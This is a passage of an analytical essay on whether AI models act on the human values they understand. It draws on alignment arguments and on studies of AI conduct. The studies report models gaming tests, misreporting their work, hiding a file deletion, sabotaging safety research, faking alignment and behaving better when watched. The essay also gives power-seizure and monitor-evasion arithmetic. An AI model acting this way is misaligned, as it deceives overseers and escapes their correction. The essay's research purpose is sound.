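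Bensinger's example of a pi-calculating AI is harder to answer, because training acts only on what a system does. Agent 1 would also pass this kind of training, as long as its programmers seemed likely to stop the drip. Training can't distinguish between two systems that respond in the same way to every example, however many good examples it uses. But this shows only that training wouldn't remove such a system, and Bensinger also needed a reason to think training would produce one.

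Mistakes in the training signal are part of that reason. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that an AI's training environment is almost never exactly what its developers think, partly because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that raters prefer a flattering falsehood in 3 cases out of 100 and the truth in the rest. A system that always tells the truth gets 97 points, while one that tells the raters whatever they want to hear gets 100, so training penalizes the honest system.

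The problem gets worse as the system becomes smarter than the people rating it. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that people won't be able to supervise such systems reliably. Bensinger added that nobody can penalize an AI for destroying the world, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

### Which goal is easiest to learn?

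In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a more general reason to expect the wrong goal. Barnett had argued that models like GPT-4 make human values easy to specify. Hubinger agreed that a better world model makes human values easier to point to, but observed that it does the same for every other goal. If training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the examples, human values have to be simpler than the alternatives for training to find them.

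Let K(*G* | *W*) be the number of bits needed to pick out the goal *G*, given the world model *W*. In a simplified version of Hubinger's argument, training chooses among the goals that fit its examples with probabilities proportional to

2^(−K(*G* | *W*)).

The table compares human values with a goal of making paperclips, using invented lengths. The paperclip AI behaves well during training so that it can make paperclips later.

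| World model | Human values | Paperclips | Odds of human values against paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 bits | 190 bits | 1 to 1,024 |
| Strong | 40 bits | 30 bits | 1 to 1,024 |
| Strong, and especially good at human concepts | 26 bits | 30 bits | 16 to 1 |

Between the top two rows, human values become 160 bits shorter, but the developers gain nothing. The number of rival goals matters too. If human values were 10 bits shorter than each of 1,024 rivals, the rivals together would still be as likely as human values. Hubinger feared that almost any long-term goal could be such a rival, since an AI with any of them would have a reason to behave as its developers wanted during training.

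An optimist could point to the bottom row. Hubinger wrote only that the relative difficulty doesn't *necessarily* change, and honesty may be unusually easy to point to in a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Nobody has measured these lengths, so the calculation doesn't show which row describes a real model. Hubinger did see some good news in language models. He thought their simplest goal might be pure prediction, which would probably be less dangerous than a hidden long-term plan, though he said the comparison between those two "could go either way".

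His argument is a good answer to the claim that better understanding must produce better goals. It is a less convincing reason to expect bad goals, because it depends on a gap that might be large, small or in our favor.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put the new case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI by a process they don't understand, and that training gives it a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to produce good conduct under ordinary conditions. A superintelligence would have far more options and would pursue those drives to ends nobody intended. Soares had made a similar argument in *A central AI alignment problem*, a post that Bensinger helped him write. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point improve suddenly, and that its good behavior would prove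 shallow at the same time.

In the book's online supplement, *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* applies the old distinction between knowing and caring to Claude. It asks how a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless can cheat on a programming task and then try to hide it. Its answer is that a model can know that something causes harm without caring, and that developers may have trained for one thing and got another.

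Yudkowsky and Soares also guess at how this happened, though they say they aren't sure. Developers rewarded Claude for code that passed its tests, so it may have acquired a drive to make tests pass, by rewriting them if necessary. It also had a drive to play an honest assistant, but sometimes the drive to pass tests was stronger. This explanation shows how training could produce a bad goal without anybody writing one.

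Like Davis's Doomimir, they compare a language model to an actress, and they add that a performance can reveal something about the performer. An audience can't tell that an actor is wicked from seeing him play a villain, but it can tell that he's strong if he does two hundred push-ups on stage. On this view, a model's performances are better evidence of its abilities than of its motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI with almost the right values would be disastrous. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

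A footnote on the same page concedes that developers wouldn't have to list every human desire, because they could in principle build an AI with the goal of doing what people mean. This answers Yudkowsky's 2007 remark that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, or at least shows how a short goal could stand in for that morality. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the idea a "pipe dream" with current methods, because developers can't reliably instill any chosen goal. They now place most of the difficulty in instilling values rather than stating them.

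The evidence for strange drives is weaker than *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* suggests. It lists cases in which models cheated, flattered users or encouraged delusions, and says its theory predicts exactly this. Carlsmith complained that people worried about AI often count bad behavior as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behavior as evidence that it's easy.

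The complaint follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a test has a 30 percent chance of an alarming result if a model has alien drives, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. An alarming result triples the odds of alien drives, and a reassuring one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After one alarming result and nine reassuring ones, the odds are less than a third of what they were. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a model with alien drives would pass ordinary tests as often as a good one, and that only strange situations can tell them apart. In that case, good behavior in strange situations has to count as evidence against alien drives.

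Their comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. One reader asked why the book had no answer to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had suggested selective breeding as a better comparison. A dog breeder can watch for aggression and choose which dogs to breed accordingly, whereas nobody checked our ancestors' motives during natural selection. Breeding is a closer match for post-training, though no breeder has had to judge an animal more intelligent than a human.

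### Does an AI's motivation have to be exactly right?

Carlsmith accepted that future AIs may well have strange motives, and that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong values as hard as it could, the result might be worthless to us. But he denied that anyone needs to build such a machine. His aim is an AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. An image classifier, for example, can be reliable enough for everyday use even though it misclassifies certain doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

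Carlsmith's argument depends on a distinction from moral philosophy. A consequentialist judges actions only by their results, so a consequentialist AI that wanted as few lies as possible would tell one lie to prevent five. An AI with a rule against lying considers only whether its present action is a lie, so it would refuse to lie now even if this led it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions the way this second AI treats lying. An AI that tried to maximize the number of instructions it ever followed would have a reason to resist being switched off, while an AI that follows the present instruction would let people switch it off.

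The book's argument also depends on AIs wanting power. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. If each of 100 drives has a 1 percent chance of being like this, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is. Carlsmith replied that an AI with a reason to seize power might still decide not to. He said the decision also depends on how content the AI is with its best safe option, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failure.

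A simple formula, which isn't his, shows how these combine. The AI tries to seize power if

*p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *S*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *A* the value it places on success, *F* the cost of failure, *I* its objection to the methods, and *S* the value of its best safe option. Let *A* be 100, *F* 50, *I* 20 and *S* 40. With a 99 percent chance of success, the left side is 78.5 and the AI makes the attempt. With a 50 percent chance, it is only 5 and the AI stays obedient. If its objection to the methods rises to 60, it stays obedient even at 99 percent.

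Carlsmith thought the book assumed that *p* is close to 1 and that the AI could find a method it doesn't object to. That may be true of a superintelligence. He was mainly interested in somewhat weaker AIs that people could still restrain, and that could help them work out how to make the next generation safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are very skeptical of this plan. In the supplement's discussion of Claude, they write that a simple system might cooperate while playing a role, but that an AI can't "sleepwalk" through a task as hard as solving alignment.

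Carlsmith also acknowledged that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years. Such an AI has a reason to look for ways around its rules, as Yudkowsky's smile-maximizing machine did each time its programmers forbade something. Strange motives would also make it harder to foresee how an AI would apply a rule in an unfamiliar case. In a January 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argued that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, which suggests that some of these cases will be very unfamiliar. He called it "extremely dangerous" to rely on alien, smarter-than-human AIs to behave well, so he shares the pessimists' worry and disagrees with them mainly about how likely a bad outcome is.

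### Byrnes and the return of the literal genie

Steven Byrnes, whose plan for adjusting a partly trained system Herd described, thinks the optimists are right about the language models they know but wrong about the AI that will follow. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he traced the niceness of these models to pretraining. When a model reads a word that a person wrote in some context, it becomes more likely to write that word in the same context. People don't learn this way. Someone who sees Ahmed waiting in a queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if he already wants some. A language model copies the behavior without needing a prior desire, so it copies human kindness too.

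Byrnes estimated that pretraining accounts for 99 percent of a language model's competence. In his partly made-up example, an untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and training on tasks with checkable answers to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95 percent. This is a little less than he claimed, but it supports his point that post-training mostly selects from what the model can already do.

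The standard mathematics of human feedback works in the same way. Developers reward high-scoring answers but penalize the model for moving far from its pretrained habits. The ideal result gives an answer *y* the new probability

P′(*y*) = P(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Σ P(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β),

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all possible answers *x*. Like the Outcome Pump, this training changes the odds of things that could already happen.

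Suppose a sensible answer has a pretrained probability of 20 percent and a score of 2. The word "bean" repeated many times has a probability of one in a billion, but the scoring network mistakenly gives it a 5. If β is 0.5, the sensible answer is still about 500,000 times as likely as the repeated word. If β is 0.1, the repeated word is about 53,000 times as likely as the sensible answer. Byrnes's imaginary opponent says that a model trained too hard does print "bean bean bean", and that this is harmless. Byrnes replies that it's harmless only because today's reinforcement learning is poor at building capable agents from scratch. A method that was good at this, with an equally careless reward, would produce a capable agent with a bizarre goal.

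Byrnes also described how the balance might shift within language models. His diagram was only a sketch, and the percentages here are invented. Suppose that after pretraining, 60 percent of a model's behavior is grumpy or incoherent, 36 percent is nice and stays nice, and 4 percent is nice until the model has an opportunity for treachery. Training on human feedback can remove the grumpy part, but raters can't tell the two nice parts apart, so those grow to 90 and 10 percent. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to enlarge the treacherous part.

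Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models. It would learn by reinforcement, as the brain does, and would not imitate people automatically. Its programmers would write its reward function in a language such as Python, and the code would shape its desires regardless of what they meant. He therefore expects the literal genie of the 2010s to return. If the programmers replaced the handwritten code with a network trained on human judgments, he thinks the AI would learn "don't get caught" instead of the intended "don't do bad things".

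He is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through innate drives such as hunger, whereas programmers will be able to choose an AI's innate drives. He believes the human genome produces compassion with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

Byrnes's case depends heavily on a forecast about technology. A commenter on his later dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that developers have kept increasing the share of reinforcement learning in language models. This brings the models closer to the systems Byrnes fears, but the commenter added that an AI built on a base of human imitation might keep human-like goals as it grows more capable. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes again after noticing how capable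 Claude had become at programming while "still behaving friendly and corrigibly". If that combination lasts as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training, it will be evidence against Byrnes's account of where the niceness comes from.

### The argument over Claude's constitution

In 2013 Phil Goetz suggested to Bensinger that an instruction in English might be safer than a formal goal. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published something close to this. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character that the company wants Claude to have. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein 2026) puts its length at more than 20,000 words. An earlier version, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, says that most unsafe behavior will come from wrong values, limited knowledge, or a lack of skill in acting on good values and knowledge. Anthropic thus accepts the pessimists' distinction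 between knowing and caring and tries to train for both.

The main dispute is over how far Claude should defer to people. The constitution asks it to put safety first and not to undermine human oversight. But it invites Claude to challenge Anthropic's mistakes and to "act as a conscientious objector" if the company asks for something wrong.

This alarmed Zack Davis, who wrote the dialogues between Doomimir and Simplicia. In *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026), he welcomed language models' subtle understanding of human values. But he worried that Claude's idea of the good might match ours in familiar cases and differ badly in cases that a powerful search would find. People can recover from that difference if they can still correct Claude. He therefore wanted the constitution to put more emphasis on deference, and saw no reason to let Claude refuse once its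 arguments had failed to persuade anyone. He also thought the passages about deference read as if the humans were begging.

Davis set out the opposing case, that people's values may fare no better under a powerful search and that a model trained on everyone's writing might avoid the quirks of any one person. He imagined a correct morality with 100 parts, where each person has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each part. The chance that someone gets every part right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if everyone's errors are different, a majority of even 101 people would almost certainly be right about every part.

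Like Loosemore's case for weak constraints, this reasoning fails if the errors aren't independent. Most human writing may share a moral blind spot, or training may distort the model's concepts in a consistent direction. Davis's own objection was that a model that reasons well about morality in words may stop acting on that reasoning as developers add new abilities.

A commenter replied that Anthropic had written the constitution for today's Claude, and that a model too willing to obey is currently a greater danger than one that sometimes refuses. This defense is reasonable for a chatbot that criminals may try to use, but it weakens as models become more powerful. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the constitution the best approach anyone is trying but doubted that it would be enough by itself.

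### An old argument with a new premise

Agreement about what AI understands is now so broad that each side's case rests on something else.

| Who | The premise that matters most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training produces drives that match good conduct only under familiar conditions, and a near miss is fatal | Good conduct that lasts when capable systems have real opportunities to misbehave |
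| Hubinger, in 2023 | Better understanding needn't make human values easier to learn than their rivals | Evidence that pretraining on human writing favors human values |
| Byrnes | Powerful AI will get its abilities from reinforcement and not from imitation | Very powerful systems that still get most of their abilities from imitation |
| Carlsmith | An AI needs only to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets | Systems that keep the rules in tests and find ways around them elsewhere |

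The rebuilt argument reaches Bensinger's conclusion but replaces the central premise of his essay. He expected a bad goal because programmers would have to write it before they or the machine could say what people value. The pessimists now expect one because training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior for a while. The new argument still uses the logic of the two agents, in which knowledge alone doesn't change a goal.

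The replacement is the older idea. Yudkowsky's smiley-face network of 2008 learned its goal from examples that failed to rule out the wrong goal, and he returned to the problem in the 2013 conversation at Open Philanthropy. Pessimists can fairly claim to have foreseen the problem with trained goals if they cite these texts, but not if they rely on "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

The change also makes the argument easier to test. If a programmer writes a bad goal into a machine that protects its goals, the bad result follows logically. But whether training produces a bad goal depends on how learned behavior carries over to new situations, which researchers can observe by putting a trained model in one.

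## Do today's models act on the values they understand?

Bensinger's genie understands human values but does not care about them, and researchers can test a language model for both properties. They can ask it what people would approve of, and they can give it a job and watch what it does. If a model did the job in a way its users hated, Loosemore would expect it to have misunderstood what they wanted, while Bensinger would allow that it might have understood perfectly well.

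### How well do models judge moral questions?

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave 12 short moral stories from earlier research to six language models and to members of the public. Both groups had to identify the morally important features of each story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its biggest lead was in identifying what mattered, and was equivalent to winning about 58 percent of its comparisons with a human answer. That margin is modest, but the researchers had kept only the best human answer to each story.

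Published stories usually leave out irrelevant details, which makes the important facts easier to find. The researchers therefore prepared 12 new stories in plainer language, with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, and recruited 586 more raters. This time three of the six models did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest, would win only about 41 percent of its comparisons. The models still explained their reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

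The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, whose answers the raters liked no better than the public's. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or raters recruited online may be unable to tell when it does, in which case their ratings of the models are weak evidence too.

Seth Lazar, who worked on this study, was more optimistic a year later. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reexamined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When leading models discussed 100 of these cases freely, they covered only about 70 percent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar then asked models to write such lists themselves, as the philosophers had. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points. On another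 100 cases, chosen to favor the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' lists with lists from 11 models. They counted 5,748 points that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only a philosopher had.

These figures are probably too high, because a long list of points will match many of the expected ones, and another AI judged the matches. The score also hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, since Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2 percent. Even a model this small now seems to know which considerations are relevant to a dilemma.

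GPT-5.4 captured 88 percent of the philosophers' points in its lists but only 68 percent in its free discussions. A model can identify a point as important and still not bring it up, for reasons that may have nothing to do with its motives.

### What the tests miss

Most moral tests are cruder than these. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticizes researchers for commonly giving a model a scenario and checking whether it picks the right action, without examining the reasoning behind the choice. Kilov and colleagues point out that a program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as saying that division always makes a number smaller. *Position* (2026) distinguishes between matching people's broad values and correctly applying the principles that turn those values into a judgment about a particular case, and argues that earlier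 work has concentrated on matching values.

Models' moral judgments can also be unstable. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted those judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

Some of this criticism sets a higher standard for understanding than the dispute requires. A program that reproduced every human verdict, mistakes included, would understand human values in the sense that Bensinger's side has in mind. The trouble with buried facts matters more, because an agent in the middle of a long task doesn't get a clear story with a moral question at the end. If it acts against somebody's wishes, it may simply have failed to notice them.

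### From answers to choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with what it picks in a detailed scenario. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps between the stated values and the actions of six models. The gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

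In studies like these, the "action" is usually another answer to a question. Someone can say that honesty is very important and that he would still lie to spare a dying friend's feelings, without contradicting himself or being indifferent to honesty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the gap also depends on how researchers elicit the preferences. A model's general statements are evidently a poor guide to its particular choices, but this kind of study can't show why.

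How models behave on real work is better evidence. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR reports that several models sometimes reward hacked when it gave them programming and AI research tasks, meaning they scored well on a measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted.

In one task, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to write a fast program but produced one that was fast only according to the scoring software. METR asked it whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably said its hacks were what the user intended.

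The ten answers are less conclusive than they look, because they all concern a single plan and o3 gave them only after someone asked. A person who takes a shortcut without thinking may also admit, if her boss asks, that it wasn't what the boss wanted.

METR came closer to ruling this out by adding instructions to another task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made hardly any difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. It planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about half to 85 percent, and METR admits that o3 may have found the scenario contrived. But a model that still cheats after being told not to almost certainly knows what the user wants.

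An earlier version of the same model cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs across a different set of METR's tasks, but in every run of one research task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more when it could see the whole scoring program because this made cheating easier and may have prompted the idea. The people METR paid to attempt the tasks also had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did.

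The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar mixture in newer models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*.

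When AISI asked about these attempts, the models called them wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that the models may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs, a model's written reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating. The model then took the action in some of these runs and held back in others.

### Indifference, competing motives or error?

When a model cheats, its behavior alone doesn't show why. The same is true of an office worker who falsifies figures to meet a quota. He may have misread the instructions, not care what the company wanted, or care about the company but be more afraid of missing the quota, and the figures would be the same in each case.

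Error is the easiest explanation to rule out. It probably explains some of the cases in which o3 thought its hack was acceptable, but it can't explain why a model would consider whether it is cheating and then proceed. Telling indifference from competing motives is much harder, because it requires knowing whether the model gave the user's wishes any weight.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether models act on the values they understand. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model tries to satisfy its developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. This is usually impossible to tell because the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about each.

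They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The model was a late version of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The belief about the grader and the leadership multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version.

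The researchers used invented documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because, when they tried stating them, some models recognized that they were being tested. One wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it identified the right one each time.

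This result is strong evidence that the model did not simply misunderstand what the leadership wanted, because the documents stated it and the model often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. The result also shows that good behavior can be weak evidence that a model is trying to do what its developers want, since the copy that kept its promise 91 percent of the time did so against what it believed they wanted.

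But the experiment doesn't establish indifference. Suppose that a model's tendency to break the promise follows the simple rule

log-odds of breaking it = *g* × *G* + *d* × *D*,

where *G* is +1 if the model believes that the grader wants the task finished and −1 if it believes that the grader wants honesty. *D* does the same for the developers, and *g* and *d* are the weights that the model gives to each. The experiment compares the case where *G* is +1 and *D* is −1 with the opposite case. The difference between them is 2 × (*g* − *d*), so it reveals which weight is larger and by how much, but not whether *d* is zero.

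The table gives the chance of a broken promise for three imaginary models. The top model has weights *g* = 2 and *d* = 0, the middle one has *g* = 3 and *d* = 1, and the bottom one has *g* = 0 and *d* = 2.

| Model | Both want the task finished | Grader wants it finished, developers want honesty | Grader wants honesty, developers want it finished | Both want honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to its developers | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
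| Cares about them, but more about the grader | 98% | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Cares only about its developers | 88% | 12% | 88% | 12% |

The experiment uses only the two middle columns, where the indifferent model and the divided one look identical. They differ only when the grader and the developers agree, so testing those two cases as well would show whether the developers' wishes had any influence of their own.

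### Where indifference could come from

In 2026, OpenAI's agents also overstepped their instructions outside such experiments, in one case carrying out an unauthorized cyberattack known as the Hugging Face incident. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that a model that seems to understand its safety instructions can still violate them because of how developers train agents. They reward a model for completing its task and penalize it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule.

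Some invented figures show the incentive. Let a completed mission be worth 10 points and a detected violation cost 30. An agent that obeys the rules completes the mission half the time and expects 5 points. One that breaks them completes it 90 percent of the time, so if the monitor catches a fraction *m* of violations, it expects

9 − 30*m*.

If the monitor catches 20 percent of violations, breaking the rules is worth only 3 points, and training favors obedience. If the agent learns with more training to avoid notice and the monitor catches only 10 percent, breaking the rules is worth 6 points, so the same training now favors violations and makes the agent less safe.

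In Baum's account, such an agent comes to treat a safety rule as an obstacle when it should treat the rule as evidence of what people intend. Loosemore demanded much the same of his Maverick Nanny, which was supposed to treat its makers' protests as evidence that it had gone wrong. Baum adds that an agent may learn to respect the rules only in situations that resemble its safety training. It could then discuss those rules sensibly in conversation but break them during a task.

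Explaining a model's behavior by training pressure therefore doesn't always rule out indifference. The pressure may leave a model with two conflicting motives, as in the middle row of the table, or it may produce a model that gives its users' wishes no weight in one kind of work and a great deal in another. Either case is consistent with the pessimists' claim about what a model can be like. Whether they are also right that developers can't do better depends on whether anyone can change the incentives, and Baum thinks a safer method of training should be possible.

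### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's researchers taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could earn high scores. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the model learned to cheat pervasively, as the researchers had expected. It also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

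Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because a model that frames a colleague evidently knows what people would object to. The training seems to have changed what the model did with that knowledge, which supports Bensinger's side of the dispute.

The researchers then found that they could largely prevent the spread by describing the cheating as acceptable during training. Jan Betley and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier in 2025 with models trained to write insecure code. Those models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but not when the training examples presented the code as material for a security class.

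The effect of permission is hard to explain if the model is simply indifferent to human values. The model performs the same acts with or without permission, and only their meaning to other people differs. If that meaning played no part in its learning, permission should make no difference. The model may be learning what sort of character it is supposed to play, and learning from forbidden cheating that the character is a villain. Its motives would then depend on its concepts, much as in Loosemore's swarm, where learning changes both.

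The rest of the result is less favorable to Loosemore. In the Anthropic experiment, a fault in one area caused the others to fail together, as his critics had feared would happen if the swarm's weak constraints weren't independent.

Training a model on mostly harmless cheating may make it more likely to cheat in harmful ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm and then cheated more on tasks where it did a lot. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were all artificial and had a similar structure, so a model may have recognized the format and repeated a habit.

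### How often do models do what users mean?

Experiments like these look for misbehavior, which makes up a minority of what models do. Even the UK institute's worst performer made no detected attempt to cheat in about 86 percent of its runs. Some of the newest models rarely cheated in a public comparison launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, which includes 25 scenarios designed to tempt agents into reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

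OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the two models came out less than two months apart, so OpenAI would have had to correct serious faults very quickly. The short gap is more a reason for suspicion than a finding, and Gray Swan's low figure for a later version of Astra gives OpenAI some independent support.

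Cheating rates vary so much between tests that no single rate describes a model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time on a set of tests by the group Goodhart Labs.

| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, general software tasks | o3 (early version) | 0.7% |
| METR, research said to have real consequences | o3 | 70% |
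| AISI, security exercises | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models | 7.8–14.1% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Goodhart Labs | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% |
| Goodhart Labs | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% |

A count of cheating also doesn't measure motive. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent might have been indifferent to the other team, but it might equally have been careless. The American standards agency NIST deliberately counts conduct as cheating without trying to decide whether the model understood what people expected of it.

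If even small models can list most of the considerations that philosophers raise, the gap between models, from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, probably doesn't come from a difference in moral knowledge. General ability doesn't explain the gap either, since AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. The institute thinks the details of training matter most. But NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of standard tests in which more capable models generally cheated more, so the relation may depend on the task. Neither result suggests that models behave better just because they understand more.

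There is also some evidence that models take a user's wishes into account. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no honest solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them, and on 20 percent when instructed not to. The same instruction lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate only from 45 to 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 percent with the instruction, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24 to 31.6 percent. A model wholly indifferent to the user's wishes would have no reason to cheat about half as often after such an instruction, unless it took the instruction as a clue that somebody would check.

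### Good behavior in front of an audience

That qualification has become important because the newest models are good at noticing tests. In a scenario with an obvious shortcut, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

Agent 1, which served its programmers only while they could stop it, would behave as Fable 5.2 did here. A conscientious employee would too, because someone who learns that a task is really a test of conduct also learns that the person who set it doesn't want shortcuts. The added line gave the model information about both the user's purpose and being watched, so the result fits either reading.

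Another of peralice's observations is harder to interpret charitably. On the Goodhart Labs tests, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. The model had at first seemed almost perfectly honest, and peralice suspected that the graders were wrongly accusing it until a closer look revealed the discrepancy. These findings come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but it would be surprising if innocent mistakes happened to make the model's solutions look legitimate.

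The opposite error is also possible. An agent may behave safely only because it misunderstood the task, and a model should not get credit for avoiding a shortcut it never noticed.

### What would count as evidence of caring?

A useful test changes one thing at a time. The table lists the expected behavior of four kinds of model, assuming the indifferent one acts only to raise its score.

| What changes | Confused about what the user wants | Indifferent to it | Cares, but has competing motives | Cares about it most |
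|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the intention more plainly | Cheats less | No change | Cheats somewhat less | Already complies |
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards the opposite | May take this as a clue to what the user wants | Follows the grader | Follows the grader more often | No change |
| The model comes to believe that nobody will check | No change | Cheats more | Cheats more | No change |

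On METR's task, o3 behaved much like the indifferent model, because plainer instructions had almost no effect. Mythos Preview looks more like the model with competing motives. No published result covers all three rows for a finished model, and the same model could fit different columns for different kinds of work.

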